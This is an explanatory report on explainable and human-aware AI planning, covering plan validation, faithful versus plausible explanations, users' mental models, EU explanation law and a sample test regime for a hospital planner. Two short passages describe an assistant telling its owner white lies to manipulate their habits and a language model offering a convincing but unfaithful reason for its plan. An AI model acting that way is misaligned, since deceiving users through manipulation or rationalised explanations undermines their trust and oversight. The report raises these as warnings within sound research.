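# Explainable and Human-Aware Planning Systems: What Trust in Them Requires

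## Basic ideas about plans, explanations and mental models

Explainable planning is a field of artificial intelligence that studies how planning systems can give people reasons for their plans. A planning system is a program that chooses a course of action to reach a goal. It might plan a Mars rover's activities for the day or a delivery truck's route. Human-aware planning, a closely related research programme, develops systems that take into account what people know and expect, because people judge plans by their own beliefs.

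Some people must approve a plan before anyone carries it out, some work beside the machine that follows it, and others are only affected by the results. They can rarely work out the plan themselves, so their trust has to rest on a check that the plan works, reasons to think it is a good plan, or an account of how the system arrived at it. These fail in different ways, and we need a few definitions to distinguish them.

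### A delivery problem

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) introduces planning with a truck that has to take a package from Paris to London. In a variant with costs, a truck and a package are at a depot, and the package has to get to a hospital. One road goes straight there over a bridge, and another route detours via the market. The planning model consists of the starting state (truck and package at the depot, all roads open), the goal (package at the hospital) and three actions.

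| Action | Preconditions | Effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Truck and package are at the same place | Package is in the truck, no longer at that place | 1 |
| Drive | Truck is at one end of an open road | Truck is at the other end, no longer at the first | Depot to hospital over the bridge 4; depot to market 3; market to hospital 4 |
| Unload | Package is in the truck | Package is where the truck is, no longer in the truck | 1 |

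A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Loading the package, driving over the bridge and unloading it has a total cost of 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. This plan is optimal because no other plan has a lower cost. Loading the package, driving to the market, driving on to the hospital and unloading it has a total cost of 1 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 9. This sequence is worse but still a plan because the package arrives.

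Researchers usually write such models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which splits them into two files. One describes the kinds of objects and the actions, and the other gives the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, state the mathematics behind the notation. A planning model is a triple M = ⟨D, I, G⟩, where I is the starting state, G is the goal, and D holds a finite set of facts and a finite set of actions. A state is simply the set of facts that are true in it. Each action *a* has a cost c(a), preconditions pre(a), facts that it adds, eff⁺(a), and facts that it deletes, eff⁻(a). If every precondition is true in state *s*, the action turns *s* into (s ∪ eff⁺(a)) \ eff⁻(a). If any precondition is false, the action is impossible there. The cost of a plan π is then

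C(π, M) = the sum of c(a) over all actions in π, if π leads from I to G; otherwise ∞.

The M on the left shows that a plan's cost depends on the planning model. If the bridge is closed in the model, the cost of the direct plan rises from 6 to infinity, and the detour, still at 9, becomes optimal. Much of human-aware planning follows from this dependence, because two people, or a person and a machine, may be using different models.

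### Planners, validators and language models

A planner is an algorithm that takes a planning model and searches for a plan. Symbolic planners work directly on the facts and actions. A typical one starts from the initial state, generates the states that the available actions produce, and chooses where to search next using a heuristic, which estimates the remaining distance to the goal. It applies an action only where the preconditions are true, so any plan it finds will work in the model. This guarantee is called soundness. Many planners are also complete, meaning they will find a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. Some prove that their plan is optimal.

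A language model can take the same PDDL files as input and write out a plan as text, piece by piece. Corrêa and colleagues point out that this procedure carries neither guarantee, and they know of no purely generative method that guarantees optimality. Even so, on 360 newly generated tasks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found working plans for 245, while the best symbolic planner in the comparison, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 within its limit of 30 minutes per task. GPT-3.5, a much older model, had solved none. The old claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date, but without checking the plan, a reader still has less reason to trust one from a language model than one from a sound planner.

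A plan validator makes up that difference. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe the standard one, *VAL*, which they first built for an international planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. In the simplest case, VAL goes through a plan action by action, checks each action's preconditions, updates the state, and then tests whether the goal has been reached. If a plan for the truck omits the loading step, the simulation fails at the unloading step because the package is not in the truck. VAL reports the flaw and can suggest a repair. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan from every language model through VAL and discarded those that failed.

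Validating a plan takes little computation because it involves no search, and the result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the plan. Validation can show that a plan works, but showing that it is the best plan requires a search through the alternatives. A validator also checks the plan only against the planning model, not against the world, so if a bridge fell last night and nobody has updated the model, a plan that crosses it will still pass.

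### Two answers to "why?"

Suppose the truck takes the market road and the dispatcher asks why. One kind of answer, a justification, gives reasons why the plan is good, such as that the bridge is closed and no other route is cheaper. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences, uses "justification" to mean an explanation of why a decision is good, whether or not it describes how the decision was made. The other kind, a process explanation, describes how the system arrived at its output, including which states the planner explored and which estimate made it prefer one over another.

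In ordinary language, "why?" can mean "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction Miller takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Physics explains why planets are spherical, but to explain why ball bearings are spherical, we have to say what their designer wanted them for. A "why?" question about a plan can be meant either way, and the person asking may not have decided which.

For most users of planners, the justification is the more useful answer. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) warn against retelling an algorithm's steps in plain English, because they think the person asking wants a particular piece of knowledge that the system must have and the person lacks. "Because it got me closer to the goal" accurately describes what many planners do, but the dispatcher learns nothing from it. In their survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision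 Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) similarly write that explanations of the algorithm serve the people who develop and debug planners, while end users are better off with explanations drawn from the planning model.

The two kinds of answer also need different checks. The claim "The bridge is closed, and every other route costs at least 9" is true or false in the planning model regardless of what produced the plan, so a symbolic planner can check it even if a language model wrote the route. A process explanation can only be checked by examining or experimenting on the system that produced the plan.

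Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind a model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose a language model proposes that a delivery take the market road on a day when the bridge is closed, and gives the closure as the reason, which convinces the dispatcher. In fact, the model copied the route from a sample plan in its instructions and would have proposed it even if the bridge had been open. Its explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would be that the route came from a sample plan for another delivery, which the dispatcher might well find too silly to believe.

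Here the unfaithful explanation happens to be a correct justification, because the detour is the best plan that day. It causes no problem until the bridge reopens. A dispatcher who took it as a description of how the planner chose the route will then expect the direct route and will not think to check.

Jacovi and Goldberg give a more serious example. A judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the program's actual reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. Some systems are prone to producing such explanations because one component makes the decision and a second, trained on explanations written by people, learns to write reasons that sound right.

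Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from the system itself, for instance from deleting the input identified as decisive in an explanation and seeing whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of a complex model will be completely faithful, since every explanation simplifies, so they ask for measures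 of how faithful an explanation is instead of a yes-or-no judgment.

### How people explain things to one another

Faithfulness concerns how an explanation relates to the system, which is a separate matter from what people want from an explanation. Miller's review is the usual starting point on what people want, and it has widely influenced work about plans, mostly through three of its findings.

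Explanations between people are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they mention only the first. Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, calls the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. "Why does the truck go by the market?" might mean "rather than over the bridge", in which case the bridge's closure is a good answer. It might also mean "rather than the van" or "rather than tomorrow", which the closure doesn't explain. The foil makes the question harder to interpret but easier to answer. Miller gives the example of a program that sorts pictures of small creatures. It can explain why a picture shows a beetle rather than a spider by mentioning six legs instead of eight, but without a foil it would have to go through the eyes, wings and stinger as well.

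Miller reports that most authors think why-questions always imply a contrast, but that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree, arguing that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, with no alternative in mind. For plans the dispute may matter little, because people tend to ask when something surprises them, and surprise implies that they expected something else. The user study in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) supports this, since participants' questions about plans took the form "why A rather than B?".

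Explanations are also selective. An event may have countless causes, and people pick one or two of them, with some bias. An answer to the dispatcher, for example, would not list every open road in the city. Explanations are also social, because people fit them to what they think the listener already believes. A fourth finding from Miller, which planning research has taken up less, is that people find statistics unsatisfying as explanations unless a cause comes with them.

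Miller observes that explainer and listener may have different goals, and that if the explainer mainly wants to be trusted, a less likely but more convincing explanation may work better than the true cause. This is surely right as a description of how people behave, but it is in tension with Jacovi and Goldberg's warning. Using it as a design rule would sacrifice faithfulness for plausibility and put every user in the position of the judge.

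### The person's mental model

If explanations are social, a system that explains its plans needs some representation of what the listener believes. Human-aware planning represents those beliefs as another planning model, in the same form as the system's own. A person's mental model, in this sense, is the planning model that the person believes the system is using. It is narrower than the everyday notion of a mental picture, which makes it possible to calculate with.

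In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti and colleagues define a human-aware planning problem by three planning models. They write R for the robot and H for the human.

- **The system's own model, Mᴿ.** The planner uses it to find plans and to compute what they cost.
- **The system's model of the person, Mᴴ with a subscript r.** It describes the person's goals and abilities as far as the system has information about them.
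- **The system's estimate of the person's mental model, Mᴿ with a subscript h.** It describes what the person takes the system's goals, abilities and circumstances to be.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2022) says the second model lets a system help people or keep out of their way. Errors in this model lead to unrealistic demands, such as a joint plan that has the dispatcher unload the truck when she is off duty. The third model is the one that matters for explanation. Suppose the bridge closed overnight, and the system's model includes the closure but the dispatcher has not heard about it. In the system's model, the market plan costs 9 and is optimal. In her mental model it also costs 9, but the direct plan costs 6, so the system seems to be wasting fuel. Neither side has made a mistake in reasoning. Telling her that the bridge is closed would resolve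 the disagreement, while showing her the planner's arithmetic again would not.

When a system's model differs from the human's mental model, the system can either act as the human expects or correct the human's model. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) illustrates both options with a robot that searches a damaged building on behalf of a commander outside. The commander's map shows a short corridor that rubble has since blocked. The robot can clear the rubble and take the corridor, as the commander expects, which makes its plan explicable but inefficient. Or it can take the route that is now best and tell the commander about the blockage. Researchers have formalized this second option as model reconciliation.

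All this depends on the system's estimate of the person's mental model, which it cannot access directly. If the estimate is wrong, the explanation may correct a belief the person never held. Kambhampati notes that there is sometimes a natural starting point, as when robot and commander set out with the same map, and that elsewhere the system has to learn the model from past interactions. A plan can also puzzle users because their powers of calculation are limited, which the survey by Chakraborti and colleagues treats as a separate cause from differing beliefs. Some of the tasks that Corrêa and colleagues used need plans of more than a thousand steps, and a person could agree with the entire planning model and still not see why such a plan is right.

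A system that can estimate what someone believes and work out which message would make a plan look right to them can also use that calculation to choose a false message. Kambhampati's example is a personal assistant that tells its owner white lies to get them to eat better.

### A short history

Work on explanation in AI began with expert systems, programs that applied large sets of rules taken from human specialists. MYCIN, a medical adviser of the 1970s, could display the rule behind each question it asked a physician. Its developer, Edward Shortliffe, had added this feature for debugging, and it displayed the rules in the programming language LISP. His group then realized that showing the rules in English would give physicians some justification for the questions. When colleagues reused the feature in a teaching program, they found that it helped students surprisingly little.

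In the early 1980s, Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* distinguished process explanation from justification. Translating a program's code or execution record into English shows people what the program did, but not why that was reasonable, because the programmer needs that knowledge only while writing the program and leaves it out of the code. For example, if a rule keeps heavy trucks off a weak bridge, the record will show that the rule applied, but not that the bridge is weak.

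In planning, the demand for explanations came from practice. *Planning as an Iterative Process* (Smith, 2012) describes how NASA scientists and engineers met every Martian night to decide a rover's work for the next day. They wanted more than the rover had time or energy to do, and they didn't know what they should want until they had looked at possible plans and objected to them. An automated planner could help with this only if it could explain, for example, why one activity came before another or why a goal had been dropped. Smith found the literature on explaining plans "surprisingly sparse".

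Explanation in general became a large subject soon afterwards, encouraged by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA formulated its Explainable AI programme in 2015, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, give its aim as systems that end users can understand and "appropriately trust", which allows for distrust when the system is wrong. Gunning (2017), in a set of slides titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, lists questions the programme was meant to answer, including "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?" and "When can I trust you?". These questions could be asked about a plan, but the programme at first concentrated on machine learning, especially classification.

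Fox and colleagues replied in 2017 that planning was well placed to meet the same need, and they called this work Explainable Planning, or XAIP. Their main argument was that planners already work from explicit models. By convention, those models contain "axioms, not advice". They state which actions are possible and leave the choice among them to the planner, so a person can read the model without knowing how the planner works. A workshop on explainable planning at the field's main conference gave researchers a place to present this work.

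In February 2018, Subbarao Kambhampati gave his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on human-aware AI. He complained that much explainable AI only pointed at things, such as the patch of an image that led to a label, and that pointing would be hopeless for explaining a decision that unfolds over many steps. He also criticized proofs of correctness in the system's own terms, which his group had already called soliloquies and which make sense to few people besides the system's builders.

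The broader term "human-aware AI" is still loosely defined. *AI-HRI Brings New Dimensions to Human-Aware Design for Human-Aware AI* (2022) observes that the address and its published version give motives and examples but no formal definition. Human-aware planning, with its three models, is more precise, and its methods have since been applied to harder problems. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies them where actions interact with continuous quantities, such as the water level in a tank. The thesis uses contrastive explanation for problems that have a plan and model reconciliation for problems that have no plan.

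## Deciding who needs an explanation and what it must achieve

Designers of a planning system must decide early who will receive its explanations and what those people should be able to do afterwards. For example, a hospital planner might produce a schedule every few minutes that assigns porters to move patients between wards, scanners and operating theatres. A coordinator approves each schedule, the porters carry it out, and patients wait their turn. An engineer maintains the software, and an auditor occasionally examines how the hospital uses it. All of these people may want explanations, but for different purposes.

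| Recipient | What the person must be able to do | What the explanation has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Find a fault | A faithful process explanation |
| Coordinator, who approves the plan | Accept or reject it | A justification that someone or something has checked |
| Porter, who works beside the system | Predict its next action | A justification, if the planner is sure to act on the same reasons next time |
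| Patient, who lives with the result | Contest the decision | A faithful account of what made the difference, in plain words |
| Auditor | Test the hospital's claims about the system | A faithful process explanation, with records of many cases |

Planning research has focused most on the coordinator's case. Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, argue that explanations matter more as a plan becomes costlier or riskier, because somebody is accountable for authorising it. In their example, a warehouse robot drives away from a shelf where a pallet is waiting, which looks like a mistake. The plan takes about 20.0 units of time, while one in which the robot picks up the pallet takes about 23.5. Seeing both figures gives the coordinator a reason to accept the odd-looking plan without knowing how the planner searched. But the comparison relies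 on the planning model, so the coordinator also needs to see the facts the model uses, such as which lifts it lists as working.

Justifications can help an engineer find faults in the planning model. If the reason given for a route is that the east lift is working, but the lift is broken, the model is wrong. Faults in the planner itself are harder to find this way, and the engineer needs a record of the search to find them. For example, a heuristic that overestimates every journey through the basement will make the planner miss good schedules, but the reasons given for the schedules it does produce may still be true.

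The porter wants to know where the system will send people next. If the planner always finds an optimal plan, "this is the cheapest schedule" both justifies today's schedule and helps the porter predict tomorrow's, which will also be the cheapest. If the planner lacks that guarantee, as a language model does, the same justification is less useful for prediction because tomorrow's schedule may not be the cheapest.

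An unfaithful explanation is worse for the patient than none, because it can lead her to try to fix the wrong thing. Suppose the planner moves a scan from two o'clock to five because the patient's record wrongly says she needs a bed instead of a wheelchair, and beds are in short supply. The hospital tells her that the scan wasn't urgent enough. She persuades her doctor to mark it urgent, but the scan stays at five because the record still lists a bed. An auditor also needs faithful explanations, but can work with logs and formulas that most patients wouldn't understand. The auditor also needs to see many cases, because nobody can tell from a single schedule that one ward always waits longest.

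### Whether trust requires explanation

All this assumes that explanations are worth having. Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018), in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, start from the premise that people must understand what an AI system is trying to achieve, and why, before they will trust it. Their method only gives users evidence for accepting or rejecting a plan, by letting them propose a different action and compare the resulting plans. But evidence can also come from elsewhere, and some philosophers think a good track record is enough.

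Alex John London (2019) makes that case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that these treatments worked justified their use. London adds that persuasive theories have often misled doctors, so preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one could harm patients. He proposes that regulators confirm that a system is accurate at a particular task and then restrict it to that task.

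Maya Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, objects to the demand for interpretability itself. She argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. There are often other ways to get those things. For example, the hospital can check whether a planner disadvantages elderly patients by comparing waiting times by age, without anyone having to understand the algorithm. Krishnan recommends stating the goal first and then asking what would achieve it. The table above is organized this way, and not every row requires a process explanation.

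In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), Cynthia Rudin agrees that explaining opaque models is a poor idea but draws the opposite conclusion. She would rather have models that people can read directly. She argues that an explanation simpler than the original model must be wrong in places, because one that matched it perfectly would be the model itself, and users can't tell where the errors are. One of her examples is a list of three short rules, using age, sex and past offences, that predicts rearrest in a Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program that can draw on more than 130 items of information.

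Rudin's argument applies only partly to planning. A specialist with enough patience can check a planning model's list of actions and preconditions, so the model is readable in her sense, but the search through millions of possible schedules is not. Her claim that readable models sacrifice little accuracy also concerns data in tables with meaningful columns, not planners. Corrêa and colleagues found that language models now rival symbolic planners, so a hospital that refused all opaque planners might lose some good schedules. It could instead keep the readable planning model, let any planner propose a schedule, and validate the result.

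Three replies to London matter for planners. The first is that reliability is measured on past cases. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A readable model from the project contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk. This held in the records because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A model with this rule would pass a test on past patients, but if used to decide admissions, it would result in asthmatics being sent home. The researchers decided against using the project's most accurate model, a neural network, because they could not tell what similar patterns it had learned. London can answer that the model had been tested for predicting deaths and not for deciding whom to admit, so his own rule would have excluded it. But somebody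 had to notice that the two tasks differed, and in this case they did so by reading a model.

The goal given to the planner may also be wrong. Suppose the hospital asks for the lowest total waiting time for eleven patients. In one schedule, ten patients wait 5 minutes and one waits 90, a total of 140. In another, all eleven wait 15 minutes, a total of 165. The planner will correctly choose the first every time, so it will score perfectly on a test of how reliably it minimises the total. The coordinator learns that the total was the wrong thing to minimise only when she asks why one patient has been waiting for 90 minutes. Smith's Mars rover scientists learned what they wanted in the same way.

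People also have to step in when something goes wrong. If a lift fails, the coordinator must know which journeys depended on it, and she can't learn this from the planner's record over the last ten thousand schedules. Krishnan could accept this without giving up her position, because a list of the affected journeys would be enough, and such a list is not an interpretation of the algorithm. Borgo and colleagues give another reason to involve people. When a problem includes times and quantities, planners often can't guarantee an optimal plan, and an expert's suggestion may be better than the planner's.

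London's position is most convincing where the task stays fixed and results come in quickly. A hospital's task changes as it opens wards and its supplier updates the software, whereas a drug's chemistry stays the same after approval. For the coordinator, a validated schedule and a good record can replace most of what a process explanation would offer. They help the patient much less, because even if a planner is right 99 times in 100, a patient affected by one of its errors cannot use that figure to show that it was wrong.

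### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their work. The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, recruitment and emergency dispatch. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices.

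The Act can apply to symbolic planners even though they don't learn from data. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, includes symbolic AI and systems based on search and optimisation among the technologies that assessment bodies may have to examine.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 13 and 14, whose wording did not change, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Machinery is now covered separately, so a planner built into a warehouse robot will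 have to meet equivalent requirements under the EU's machinery law.

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 13* requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must be correct and comprehensible, and must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps to explain an output. These rules require intelligibility and true statements about the system in general, but a provider could meet them without giving a faithful account of how any one output came about.

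The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily. For a coordinator, validated justifications could cover most of these requirements. However, overseers are also expected to detect anomalies, and a fluent explanation that hides how the system works would make that harder. The article does not use the word "faithful", and it qualifies all these abilities with "as appropriate and proportionate".

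The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles affected people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's actual role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A hospital, for example, could not say that staff decided when they had only pressed a button. The wording does not, however, require an account of the system's internal process. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, interprets the article more strictly. It calls for explanations that include the specific data used and enable people to recognise a violation of their rights.

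The right to an explanation in Article 86 already formally applies. The amendments did not postpone the chapter it belongs to, and *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms that the general starting date remained 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the rules for that classification do not apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

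Data protection law imposes a stricter duty. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, the information she received showed a very good credit standing. Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not explain the refusal.

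The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, that a person could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. It must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the protected information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

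The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A statement such as "with one fewer missed payment you would have passed" is short enough for anyone to follow, and a tester can check it by changing the data and running the system again. It doesn't explain the calculation, but it describes how the output depends on the input, which is usually more useful to someone who wants to contest a decision.

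The ruling interprets a right in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. That right covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects, so it will rarely apply to a delivery route. Article 86 is broader in one respect, because it includes decisions that a person makes with the help of a system's output, but it does not apply where another EU law already provides the right.

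The best-known guidance in the United States, the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. It lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and so recommends explaining both how a system reached its decision (explainability) and what the output means to the person using it (interpretability). An earlier NIST report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), is more explicit about faithfulness, which it calls "explanation accuracy" and treats as a separate principle from being meaningful to the recipient. Of these texts, only the Court's ruling legally requires a faithful account of an individual decision.

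### A requirement for a hospital transport planner

How much of this binds the hospital depends on what its planner does. Dispatching ambulances is a high-risk use under Annex III, and so is assigning work to porters according to their individual behaviour or personal traits. Booking journeys to the scanner is neither of these uses. Under the amended Act, a system used solely for efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health. Even then, the planner is high-risk under Annex I only if it belongs to a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside assessment. As long as a coordinator genuinely makes the decisions, the ruling on automated decisions probably doesn't apply.

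A hospital might therefore have few legal duties to explain its schedules but still want to explain them. A requirement that says only "The system shall be explainable" would not help, because no test could show that a supplier had failed to meet it. Each clause of the requirement below names a recipient and a test. The numbers are illustrative, and a hospital should set its own based on how much harm an error would do.

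1. **Coordinator, comparing plans.** For any journey in a proposed schedule, the coordinator can name another porter, time or route. Within ten seconds the system shows a schedule that includes it, with the difference in waiting time and missed appointments, or states why no such schedule exists.
   *Test:* Testers collect 200 questions from real shifts. A validator checks every alternative schedule against the original planning model, and all must pass. The requested change must also do useful work in the new schedule. In the first alternative that Cashmore and colleagues generated, the robot picked up the pallet and put it straight down again, which did not answer the question. Where the system claims that no schedule exists, a complete planner must confirm it.

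2. **Coordinator, accepting or rejecting.** Each explanation lists the facts about lifts, staff and patients on which the schedule depends, with the time of the last update.
   *Test:* Coordinators review 60 schedules in a simulated shift. Twenty contain a planted fault, and in half of those the planning model itself is out of date, so that a validator would miss it. Each coordinator must reject at least 18 of the 20 and accept at least 36 of the 40 sound ones. A second group reviews the same schedules without explanations, and the first group must make fewer errors.

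3. **Porter.** The handset shows the next journey and any event that would change it.
   *Test:* Testers pause the simulation at 50 points and ask porters where the system will send them next, and where it would send them if a named lift failed. At least 45 answers to each question must match what the planner then does.

4. **Patient.** When the hospital postpones a journey by more than an hour, the patient can ask why. The answer names a recorded fact about the patient or the hospital that made the difference, in words that the patient can understand.
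   *Test:* For 100 such answers, testers change only the named fact in the stored data and run the same version of the planner again. The journey must move back to within an hour of its original time in all 100. They then change facts that the hospital has declared irrelevant, such as the patient's home address. If the journey moves, the system fails. Separately, at least 18 of 20 patients must be able to say what they would need to correct or dispute.

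5. **Engineer and auditor.** The hospital keeps the planning model, the input data, the planner's version and settings, and a record of its search for every approved schedule for a year.
   *Test:* An auditor picks 100 old schedules at random and reproduces each one exactly from the records. An engineer receives ten copies of the planner, each with one planted fault in the planning model or the search, and must locate at least nine.

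The second clause guards against a supplier who makes coordinators more suspicious of everything. Those coordinators would catch all the planted faults but wrongly reject sound schedules. The two halves of the fourth clause are independent, so an answer that patients find perfectly clear still fails if changing the fact it names doesn't change the journey.

If a language model writes the schedules, the fourth and fifth tests need adjusting, because the same input may produce a different schedule each time. Testers would have to run the planner many times with the original fact and many times with the changed one, then compare how often the journey is late.

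## Answering questions about a plan

A hospital coordinator can question a plan by proposing a different porter and looking at the resulting schedule. This is one kind of question, and Fox and colleagues listed six in 2017. The six kinds call for different calculations, and some are much harder to answer than others.

### The six questions

People who ask a planner "Why did you do that?" may want to know what the action is for, or why the planner didn't choose an alternative. In a long plan, people may not see an action's purpose, so the answer should name the later action that depends on it. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon, for no obvious reason. The network will need that configuration for the evening peak, when demand will be too high to switch. In a short plan, people can usually see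 what an action is for. A dispatcher who asks why the truck drives over the bridge knows that it has to reach the hospital, and is probably asking why it doesn't take another route she has in mind.

A user who asks "Why didn't you do X instead?" has named an alternative. The system should show that a plan with X fails or is worse, though showing that it is no better is usually enough. To compare the plans, the system needs a criterion for "better", because one plan may be quicker and another cheaper.

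A dispatcher who asks "Why is your plan more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine?" may be comparing the plans by a measure that the planner didn't use. In 2017, several planners could minimise the duration of a plan with timed actions, but almost none could minimise its total cost. The validator VAL can calculate the cost of both plans afterwards. If the dispatcher's plan is cheaper but the planner's is quicker, the right answer is that the planner was minimising time.

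"Why can't you do that?" is easy to answer when a precondition is false. For example, a truck can't unload a package that it isn't carrying, and VAL will report this. The question is much harder when the action is possible but makes the goal unreachable, or when the problem has no plan at all, because the answer is then a claim about every possible sequence of actions. A model checker, which examines all the states a system can reach, can sometimes prove such a claim. But no one can follow a search through millions of states, and Fox and colleagues left open how to turn one into a short argument.

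The last two questions come up while a plan is under way. Someone who asks "Why do I need to replan at this point?" wants to know which condition has changed and why it matters. In one example, an underwater vehicle inspecting a structure detects at time 215 that it can't travel directly between two points further along its route. Its software keeps a list of the facts that the plan's actions depend on. The connection between those points is on the list, so the software can report both the change and the action it will prevent, which is due at time 401.

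An observer may ask "Why do I not need to replan?" after noticing a real deviation from the plan. If a current slows the vehicle but the schedule has enough slack, the answer is that the remaining actions will still work. The observer may also ask because they expected something else, even though everything is going as planned. The system then has to correct what the observer believes, which the next section covers.

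### Replanning with the person's alternative

A planning system can answer several of these questions by showing the original plan next to one that includes what the person suggested. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, by Krarup and colleagues, describes how to automate this. In the delivery problem from the first section, the direct plan over the bridge costs 6. Suppose the dispatcher asks why the truck doesn't go by the market.

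1. The dispatcher selects the drive from the depot to the market and asks why it is not in the plan. Her foil is any plan that includes this drive, so she doesn't have to work out the rest.
2. A program turns the foil into a constraint on the planning model. It adds a new fact, "the truck has driven from the depot to the market", which is false at the start. It gives the drive an extra effect that makes the fact true, and it adds the fact to the goal. A sequence without the drive no longer counts as a plan.
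3. The original planner solves the changed model. It loads the package, drives to the market, drives on to the hospital and unloads.
4. VAL checks the new plan against the original planning model, as it can the first plan. This catches mistakes that the change may have introduced.
5. The program displays the two plans side by side, highlights the differences and gives the costs, 6 and 9.

The program forbids an action in a similar way. It adds a fact that is true at the start and required by the goal, and makes the unwanted action delete that fact. Other constraints fix the order of two actions or restrict an action to a certain period. The dispatcher can also add a second constraint to the first and continue from there.

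The result is a justification, so it would work equally well for a plan that a language model wrote. However, the comparison can mislead if the planner doesn't guarantee optimal plans, because the planner may find a poor version of the dispatcher's idea and make the idea look worse than it is.

Sometimes no plan exists for the alternative a user suggests. In the warehouse example used by Krarup and colleagues, a user asks why the robot Tom prepares a shelf instead of picking up the pallet in front of him. If Tom picks it up, both robots will be carrying pallets. They can put a pallet down only on a prepared shelf, no shelf is ready, and a robot can't prepare one while carrying a pallet. Picking up the pallet therefore leads to a dead end, and explaining this fully answers the user's question.

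### When the planner undoes the suggestion

Suppose roadworks raise the cost of the road from the market to the hospital from 4 to 8. Delivering the package via the market now costs 1 + 3 + 8 + 1 = 13. But the planner can also satisfy the dispatcher's constraint by driving to the market and straight back, then loading the package and crossing the bridge, which costs 3 + 3 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 12. An optimal planner will choose this absurd plan because its total cost is lower. The truck visits the market, as the constraint requires, but the dispatcher learns nothing about delivering the package via the market.

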